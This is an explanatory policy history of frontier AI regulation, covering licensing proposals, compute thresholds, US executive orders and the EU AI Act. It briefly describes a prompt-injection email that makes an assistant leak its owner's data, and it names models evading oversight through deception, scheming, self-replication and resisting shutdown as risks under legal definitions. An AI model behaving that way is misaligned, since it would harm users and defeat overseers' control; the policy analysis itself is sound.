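Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a much more detailed case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July. The 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, and they caution that not all of them endorse every claim. They define a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They include models that only might have such capabilities because they want developers to take precautions before anyone knows what a model can do.

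The definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. For example, one group of researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for poisons, and it found more than 40,000 candidate molecules. Anderljung and colleagues think more targeted laws suit such tools, because whoever builds one intends the harm or at least foresees it, whereas the developer of a general model may not foresee its dangerous skills.

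"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers add compute and data, but some skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, seem to have appeared suddenly. Other researchers dispute this reading of the evidence, as the paper acknowledges. Customers find further abilities after release by retraining a model or giving it tools. Rules for particular sectors, such as hospitals and power stations, may miss a skill that nobody predicted, and they don't cover a criminal who uses that skill outside those sectors.

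The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably make a released model behave as they intend. Users find wordings that get around its refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send the attacker its owner's private data.

The proliferation problem arises because a model costs far more to train than to run. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to create. Meta announced LLaMA in February of that year and let researchers apply for the model's weights. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

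All three problems would remain if malicious people were the only danger. Three of the paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities are ones a person would use against others: help with biological or chemical weapons, personalised disinformation, and cyberattacks. The fourth is evading human control through deception and obfuscation. Anderljung and colleagues say it is unclear whether models will develop in this direction, but that it "seems rash to dismiss the possibility".

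The agent-centred view also accounts for a few of the proposed duties. Developers would have to assess how controllable a model is, including whether it can deceive its evaluators. Frontier developers might also have to use training methods that guard against models recognising their situation and deceiving people.

### A licence to deploy or a licence to develop

Licensing is the strictest part of a larger scheme. Governments would first bring companies, academics and consumer groups together to write safety standards. They would then let regulators see what developers are doing, through compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To make companies follow the standards, Anderljung and colleagues consider voluntary certification, which they expect to be too weak, and an authority that could fine or publicly name offenders after a breach. Licensing is meant to prevent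 breaches.

The standards include a scale that connects test results to decisions about release.

| Result of the assessment | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Releases the model without extra restrictions | A chatbot that answers primary-school biology questions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Restricts transfer of the weights and watches closely, perhaps for a year | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights |
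| Severe risk in some uses, safe in others | Checks who its customers are and blocks some applications | An assistant that helps to design vaccines and could also predict which pathogens escape them |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot contain | Withholds the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself |

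A licence to deploy would work like the approval of medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing. A licence to develop would apply before training. To get one, a company might have to show that it could protect the model from theft and that it had assessed the risks of the planned training run.

Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons for the development licence. Someone can steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also use models internally and let paid testers try them, which can have effects outside the company. Some developers may never release a model but sell what it helps them invent. Risk before release is central to the agent-centred view, yet none of these reasons depends on a model having goals of its own. Two months earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had given an agent-centred reason, that a model could plant flaws in its developer's code, but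 Anderljung and colleagues do not use it to argue for the development licence.

The paper cites precedents from fields that regulate research as well as sales. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and its flights are restricted. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, undergo a security assessment and accept inspections. The pathogen rules are a useful analogy for preventing theft, but they depend on an official list of agents already known to be dangerous, and nobody can draw up such a list for models that don't exist yet. The aircraft is the better analogy for loss of control, since an experimental plane can crash and kill people without anyone intending it.

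Anderljung and colleagues wanted to reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. They did not want to license the models of 2023, because none appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities and licensing them could create "excessive regulatory burdens". They also noted that a government could license either the activity or the company, so a licence need not apply to individual models.

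An appendix considers using a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide in advance which training runs to cover. By the estimates it cites, no existing model had used that much compute. A company that can buy that much can probably also afford to comply. But as algorithms improve, models trained just below the threshold will be more capable each year, so the threshold might have to fall over time. The appendix makes no firm recommendation. The same figure and very similar wording about evading human control appeared that October in President Biden's executive order on AI.

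### Incumbents, open models and missing standards

OpenAI would have been among the first companies to qualify for the licence that Altman, its chief executive, was requesting, and critics saw the proposal as a way to keep competitors out. Altman answered that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own (GeekWire, 2023). Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that licensing could centralise power. They suggest subsidies for smaller developers and powers to stop abuses of market dominance.

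A high threshold protects a start-up that never comes near it, but does much less for a company that is catching up with the leaders. That company would need its first licence just as it became a serious competitor, and it would have to get it from officials who had learned the subject from those leaders. The critics were right about this, and the paper's suggested remedies, such as a waiting period before officials may work for the companies they regulate, would reduce the problem without removing it.

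In May 2025 Altman told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier request for a licensing agency. This change of position doesn't settle why he had asked for licences, because a company would have had good reason to keep asking for them whether it valued them as a barrier to competitors or thought them essential to safety.

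Licensing would probably have burdened open models most, because a developer can't recall weights after publishing them. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good but would still hold back frontier models until release is demonstrably safe. Someone could also take an open model below the compute threshold and train it past that threshold, so they suggest some minimal requirements for open models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute. This would extend the rules well beyond a handful of giant companies.

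Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, objected that same month that strict licensing would concentrate power in the companies and governments that kept access to the best models. He wanted the law to regulate how models are used. His warning about power applies whether one fears people misusing models or the models themselves. But rules on use do little to stop an anonymous criminal with a private copy, and even less to stop a model from causing harm during development. Some supporters of licensing wanted it partly to limit access. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the research organisation RAND, who wanted to ensure that powerful models "can't be freely shared around the world, including to our competitors". This national-security argument applies equally to a model with no tendencies of its own.

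The most damaging objection in 2023 was that no one had standards for granting or refusing a licence. Two days after the hearing, *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, said Altman's proposal was not "ready for prime time".

The paper largely agrees with this criticism. It says that good evaluation methods do not yet exist and that premature rules could entrench bad practice. It proposes that governments build standards and expertise first, then introduce licensing later if the risks grow. This is reasonable, but it left legislators in 2023 with no standards on which to base a licence. A licence aimed at loss of control would also have depended on propensity tests, which were the least developed type of evaluation.

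### The congressional fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith had written his report on power-seeking AI. Critics told Politico that the network was focusing Congress on speculative catastrophes and steering it towards licensing rules that would favour the leading AI companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellows were there to promote their funder's views.

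As in Britain, the fellows' access to government is only weak evidence that the proposal came from them. Altman made his request in public, several senators immediately welcomed it, and the fears they expressed ranged from elections to employment. Licensing had other sponsors, though the fellows may have kept some offices interested in it.

### Why no licensing law followed

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page legislative framework in September 2023, which did not become law. They proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, and gave GPT-4 as an example. Two months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had advised against licensing models of that generation. The framework also covered models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, so it combined rules based on the type of model with rules based on its use.

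The Senate's main effort was instead a series of nine closed meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held with technology executives and others. The meetings led to a report that emphasised funding for AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that this secrecy left the press and the public with little understanding of the proposals or of the need to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg had opposed the closed meetings from the start, but they also report that bills on deceptive election material and personal privacy failed despite support from both parties, which is a reason to doubt that secrecy was decisive. Congress was failing to pass AI laws of nearly every kind, so the absence of a licensing law is poor evidence that members had considered the agent-centred case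 and rejected it.

Licensing then became politically harder. Republicans, who controlled Congress from January 2025, focused on innovation, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. By May 2025, Altman was also no longer arguing for licensing.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

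Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on 29 September 2025 with a bill that replaced the licence with compulsory testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over the code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released a covered system, including as an open model, without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

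The department could not refuse permission over poor test results, since a developer would comply simply by taking part and supplying what officials request. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding and no formal power of oversight, but still calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalties. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This order, with evidence and standards before licences, is close to what Anderljung and colleagues had recommended and largely answers the objection about missing standards.

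The definitions clearly reflect the agent-centred view. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that pursues goals its designers did not intend or that subverts oversight or shutdown. "Scheming behavior" means deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding true capabilities and objectives. Both count as an "adverse AI incident", as do weaponisation by foreign enemies, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market.

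The programme must collect data on how likely each system is to cause an adverse incident, so under these definitions officials would have to estimate how likely a model is to scheme, which requires a propensity evaluation. Senators worried only about misuse would have had no reason to ask for one. The definition of loss of control is very loose, however. It also covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200 would qualify. Since the definition guides testing and triggers no fine, the likely harm is muddled data.

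The bill's sponsors may not have held the agent-centred view. In September 2026, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He described AI agents as products, wanted their makers to pay for the damage the agents cause, and opposed letting AI companies write the regulations.

That same month, he and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on the 2025 bill, citing recent break-ins by AI agents. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action before the November elections, while Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had by then proposed a stricter bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal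 agency exists to protect the public.

The Risk Evaluation Act had not become law by early December 2026. The last step shown in a mid-2026 copy of Legisletter's *S. 2938* was the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the new Congress in November.

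## The 2023 US executive order and its compute threshold

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of very large AI models to tell the federal government what they were training and how their safety tests had turned out. He relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents wide powers over industry in the name of national defence. He therefore didn't need Congress to pass a new law, but his successor could also cancel the requirement without Congress.

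The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists eight principles. Most concern already familiar harms, such as discrimination in hiring and housing, fraud, loss of privacy and pressure on workers. The rules for large models fill only a few pages.

### What companies had to report

The rules apply to a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels), and works in a wide range of contexts. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It also performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The definition includes three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

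- making it much easier for people without expertise to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Adding safeguards doesn't exempt a model from the definition. For example, a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent qualifies even if its developer has trained it to refuse. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended much the same approach five months earlier.

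Nobody can apply this definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order also set a compute threshold. Until the Secretary of Commerce worked out better technical conditions, the reporting duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations, which are calculations on whole numbers, prevented a company from doing some of the arithmetic in whole numbers and leaving it out of the total. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

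The order required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The rule applied to clusters in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The government would therefore know where a company could train a covered model, even if the company did not report the model itself.

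Developers had to describe any training under way or planned, say who held the finished model's weights, and explain how they secured both. They also had to report the results of red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, developers had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

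The duty covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so a developer that never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report. Companies could also release a model with alarming test results once they had reported them. This was far weaker than the licence Altman had requested in May. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports and the same 10^26 threshold, and estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to comply. It had not finalised the rule when Biden left office.

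### Where the words about human control came from

In the July 2023 version of "Frontier AI Regulation", three months before the order, Anderljung and colleagues list "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" among their examples of dangerous capabilities. The order adds "or oversight" and changes "and" to "or". It is very unlikely that two groups of writers chose "through means of deception" and "obfuscation" independently.

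The order's wording also resembles the paper's on the other two dangers. Anderljung and colleagues describe a model that lets a non-expert "design and synthesize" biological or chemical weapons, and the order uses both verbs. Their footnote on cyberattacks refers to the automation of "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and the order uses those words too. So the drafters seem to have taken most of a list, including the evasion of human control, either from the paper or from a source common to both. This makes the shared phrase about human control weaker evidence that they were particularly interested in rogue AI than it would be if they had borrowed nothing else.

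The drafters left out the paper's fourth danger, highly persuasive disinformation aimed at individuals, and kept the evasion of human control, presumably on purpose. They also made the wording about evasion vaguer. Anderljung and colleagues describe a model that itself evades control, and explain in a footnote that they mean systems with "the ability and the propensity" to deceive their users. The order's phrase, "permitting the evasion" of oversight, could also describe a model that helps a person hide from the authorities.

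Part of the order's drafting is public, though how the list reached the White House is not. In December 2023 Politico reported, in *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order*, that RAND had helped write the order and had promoted its reporting requirements for the most powerful systems. Its sources were a researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House. A RAND spokesman confirmed that its staff had taken part in the drafting, and said that the organisation exists to do research and share it with policymakers.

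This is better evidence than the reports about congressional fellows, because RAND confirmed its part and Politico linked it to specific provisions. It still doesn't show what the drafters feared, since Open Philanthropy paid for work on pandemics as well as on AI, and RAND has advised the American military since the 1940s. Personal connections are a poor guide too. Anderljung and colleagues thank two senior Open Philanthropy staff members for comments on their paper, but also Jeremy Howard, who opposed strict licensing.

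### The case for misuse as the real motive

Two of the three listed dangers, weapons and cyberattacks, are ways for people to harm other people. The term "dual-use" also suggests a concern with misuse by people, since officials normally use it for goods whose export they want to control because they have both civilian and military applications, such as lasers.

The lower threshold for biological models is stronger evidence. A system that predicts protein structures has no plausible route to seizing power, so only its possible use in making a pathogen or toxin explains why the order set the reporting threshold at a thousandth of the usual compute. The order also applied the 10^26 figure to a problem unrelated to machine goals. It called for American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a large model that could be useful in "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until the Secretary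 of Commerce chose a better test, a model counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster above the size threshold.

The government's own testing programme had a similar slant. The order directed the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy-security threats, solely to guard against them. The American AI Safety Institute titled its July 2024 draft guidance for developers *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

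Fear of misuse is enough to explain almost everything the order required. The only remaining signs of the agent-centred view are the phrase in the definition and the line about self-replication in the reporting duties, and even self-replication could interest an official who was thinking of computer worms. Without these two passages, the same companies would have reported on the same models at the same thresholds, but their test results would have covered one fewer subject.

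The text of the order isn't enough to establish how much influence people who feared rogue AI had, but they may have mattered more to the decision to have reporting duties at all than to the wording of those duties. A White House concerned with terrorism and hackers had many other ways to respond, including the DNA synthesis rules in the same order, and RAND reportedly pressed for reporting by model developers in particular.

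### How to count to 10^26

During training, a language model reads a stretch of text, predicts each next token, and has its parameters adjusted so that the predictions improve. To process one token, the program multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many, or four more. The total is therefore about

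C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting a token again each time the model rereads it. With one trillion parameters, each token costs about 6 × 10^12 operations. Dividing 10^26 by 6 × 10^12 gives 1.67 × 10^13, so this model reaches the threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens. A model half the size could read twice as much, 33.3 trillion tokens, before it had to report.

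A training run at the order's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, so few organisations would reach it by accident. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. At this rate, the run would take around 70 million chip-hours, at about $2 each. This estimate covers only the final run and excludes staff, data and failed experiments.

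Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about 3 per cent of the American threshold. Counting all the parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10^25.

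### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the fullest case for using training compute in law. They argued that it rises with capability, that developers can calculate it before training ends, that outsiders can verify it, and that no other single measure does as well on all these points. Test scores, for instance, are available only once there is a model to test. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford to reach it.

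But Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use the threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely, and then to use evaluations to decide what precautions the developer must take. Biden's order fits this advice quite well, since crossing the threshold only triggered reporting requirements. The legal research institute LawAI gave California similar advice, calling compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations a promising complement.

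Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation" with 23 others. The paper suggests a compute threshold as an initial way to identify frontier models. A year later, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called the thresholds then in force shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related objection when he vetoed a bill that autumn.

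Hooker pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. A research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations by the formula. Meta released Llama 3 8B seven months later. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations. Llama 3 8B used less than a fifth of Falcon 180B's training compute and did better on common tests.

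Examples like this show that a fixed threshold goes out of date, as Anderljung and colleagues had themselves expected to happen when algorithms improved. They don't show that compute is useless for finding the most capable models at a given time, because Meta's largest Llama 3 models were better than its 8-billion-parameter one. Hooker's criticism is most persuasive when a law treats every model below the threshold as safe.

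*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If this pace continued, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10^24 three years later. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the gain came from methods that work better the more compute a developer has, so small models improved much more slowly than the average rate. This supports the case for thresholds, since it implies that the largest developers benefit most from better algorithms.

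### What changed after 2024

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also weakened the link between training compute and capability. Their developers improve performance partly by letting the models compute for longer after training, and the formula does not count that computation. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 per cent when testers let it use 172 times as much computation, although its training compute was the same in both tests. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimated that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got better returns from refining a smaller model.

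Distillation, or training one model on the output of another, creates a bigger gap. The second model benefits from the computation that went into the first, but a threshold applied to each model separately doesn't count it. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. DeepSeek then trained smaller models on 800,000 worked examples, most of them produced by R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school competition. A model of the same size solved only 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead gave it the kind of trial-and-error training that had produced R1. Even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, too small to meet Biden's definition, solved 55.5 per cent.

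These results concern mathematics problems rather than weapons, and a distilled model usually has narrower skills than its teacher. They are still a real problem for a rule meant to catch dangerous capabilities wherever they appear, but less so for one meant to give the government early notice, because somebody normally has to train the large model first.

The compute used to train a biological model can be only loosely related to its risk. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released Evo 2, a model of DNA with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. Training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, 22 times the order's threshold for such models. Its developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants to make it less useful for designing pathogens. A model trained on those viruses with a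 tenth as much compute would probably be more worrying, but both models would have been above the threshold.

Meanwhile, more companies were about to cross the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was one of the first models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed that figure by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed the European Union's lower figure of 10^25. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would instead cover about 14 to 16 new models a year.

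Given these forecasts, legislators have to choose how the threshold should change over time. If it rises with the industry, it covers few companies, but it stops covering models that seemed dangerous enough to supervise two years earlier. If it stays fixed, or falls as algorithms improve, it keeps covering the same capabilities but includes more and more developers. The right choice depends on the danger. A rising threshold makes sense if the fear is that the newest system will do something nobody has seen before, as in much agent-centred writing. It makes less sense if the fear is that a model will provide a recipe for a pathogen, because the recipe remains just as deadly when better models exist.

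Neither kind of threshold measures a model's tendencies. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* discusses compute thresholds as a proxy and borrows the word "misspecification" from technical AI safety, where it describes a system whose stated goal differs from what its designer wanted. Similarly, when a legislature regulates compute because it is worried about behaviour, its statute targets something different from what it wants to control.

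### Revocation and the order of June 2026

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to end the measures President Biden had taken to regulate advanced models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The Trump administration saw AI as a race with China and thought the US would win it with a hands-off policy.

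In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding flaws in software. The White House then prepared a new order, but Trump withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because he thought it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. The draft had asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days and kept the rest of the structure largely intact.

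Executive Order 14409 has no compute threshold. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA, a Defense Department intelligence agency, makes the final decision on which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before providing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Under one clause, these provisions cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

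| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | A classified test of cyber capability |
| When a developer can know | Before training | After the government has assessed the model |
| What the developer does | Must report plans, security and test results | May offer the model for up to 30 days of review |
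| Dangers named | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security, meaning protection from threats such as cyberattacks. Evasion of human control is no longer among the criteria. Klare lists rogue behaviour by advanced models among the developments that made the administration reconsider, so concern about it may have helped to produce the order. But the order's only test is for skill at breaking into computers, and fear of criminals and hostile states is enough to explain that. An administration that had revoked Biden's order and distrusted talk of AI safety still ended up examining models before release. This is probably the clearest sign in either order that a government can adopt a model-level policy without the agent-centred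 view.

Testing for the capability itself answers much of Hooker's objection. A distilled model that can break into networks should fail the test however little compute went into it, provided its developer submits it. But the government learns about the danger later, once there is a model to test. The Congressional Research Service also points out that coverage will be patchy if major developers decline to take part.

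It is doubtful that they are free to decline. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime that is voluntary "in name only". The think tank is a liberal critic of Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which comes from the political right, makes the same argument about the same two cases. Congress had declined in 2023 to create a power to hold back releases. By 2026 the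 government had that power in practice, without the published standards that Anderljung and colleagues thought should come first.

### The missing definition

The order did not define "covered frontier model" and gave officials until 1 August to work out the test for it. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was ready but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The framework was still confidential five weeks later, when OpenAI said it had submitted its new model GPT-6 Astra for review (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In early October, Democrats in Congress were pressing for answers (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among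 the questions without a public answer.

So by mid-October 2026 there was no public definition to compare with Biden's. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes covered models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, but this is its own interpretation. That description would also fit poorly with a test of cyber skills alone, since a fairly specialised hacking model might pass and a more capable general model might not.

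Keeping some of this secret makes sense, because a published test would help foreign governments work out which attacks the NSA can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that reason but objects that smaller companies and outside researchers can't find out where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to the NSA both setting the standard and judging models against it. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models first.

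Unlike classified tests, the compute threshold let anyone who knew the two numbers in the formula check whether Biden's order applied, even if the answer revealed little about the danger. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their classified tests but also publish a compute or capability screen, and update it over time, so that developers know when to expect a review.

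## How the EU AI Act came to regulate general-purpose models

The European Union put its compute threshold in a statute, the AI Act, which a new leader cannot revoke by signing an order. Since August 2025 the Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the first draft in April 2021. That draft regulated uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models. Those rules were added over the next two and a half years, while the member states' governments (acting through the Council) and the elected Parliament negotiated the text.

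### A draft built on uses

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few uses, put safety and documentation requirements on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most others alone. A language model has no single purpose, so it didn't fit these categories. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared the attempt to include such systems to fitting a square peg into a round hole. If an American company had trained a model and a Dutch start-up had built a tool on it to rank job applicants, the draft would have required the start-up to meet the high-risk requirements, including those on training data it had never seen. The American company would have had no obligations.

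Slovenia chaired the Council in late 2021 and added an article on "general purpose AI systems", which mostly confirmed that supplying one did not by itself bring a company under the law. France chaired next and proposed an amendment that would have given the original developers duties of their own. *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, dates this amendment to 13 May 2022.

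The Council's position of December 2022 kept the French idea in a weaker form. Developers whose systems could serve a high-risk purpose would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, and the Commission would decide later which ones. A developer could avoid these requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted this position, so the governments had started work on general-purpose AI well before the public alarm of 2023.

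### Two campaigns for the same rule

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that lobbied in Brussels throughout the negotiations, was the most likely advocate of the agent-centred view in the drafting. On the *About us* page of its AI Act website, it describes its work as reducing "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". It became widely known in March 2023 for an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

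Yet *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), the Future of Life Institute's main early paper on the subject, doesn't mention loss of control. It argues that small European firms cannot make an American model comply with the law, and that the model's creator is best placed to assess it. One flaw in a general-purpose model can spread to hundreds of products. The paper's examples include an anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 and models that reveal personal data. Part of its argument comes from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation concerned with responsible AI. The closest it comes to the agent-centred view is the remark that these systems often surprise their developers, as when GPT-3 learned to write simple programs.

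It nonetheless proposed strict requirements. Developers would have had to assess foreseeable misuse and, before selling a general-purpose system, pass a conformity assessment involving an outside body. The adopted Act is less strict with model developers.

By July 2023 the institute had changed its emphasis, and its *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) opened with warnings from AI pioneers about "the safety threat from advanced AI systems". According to NEWS.am, Politico credited the institute with influencing some of the Act's most controversial elements, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side. This is good evidence that the institute affected the law, but weaker evidence that the agent-centred view did, because the institute had made its case with arguments about supply chains that a legislator could accept without thinking about machine goals.

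Other people made those arguments for their own sake. In April 2023 Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, a policy brief that attracted more than 50 signatories, according to the AI Now Institute, where two of the brief's authors worked. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, had just criticised the pause letter for distracting from harms that companies were already causing. She and her co-authors wanted to regulate models because they believed the companies that build them should be responsible for what they supply.

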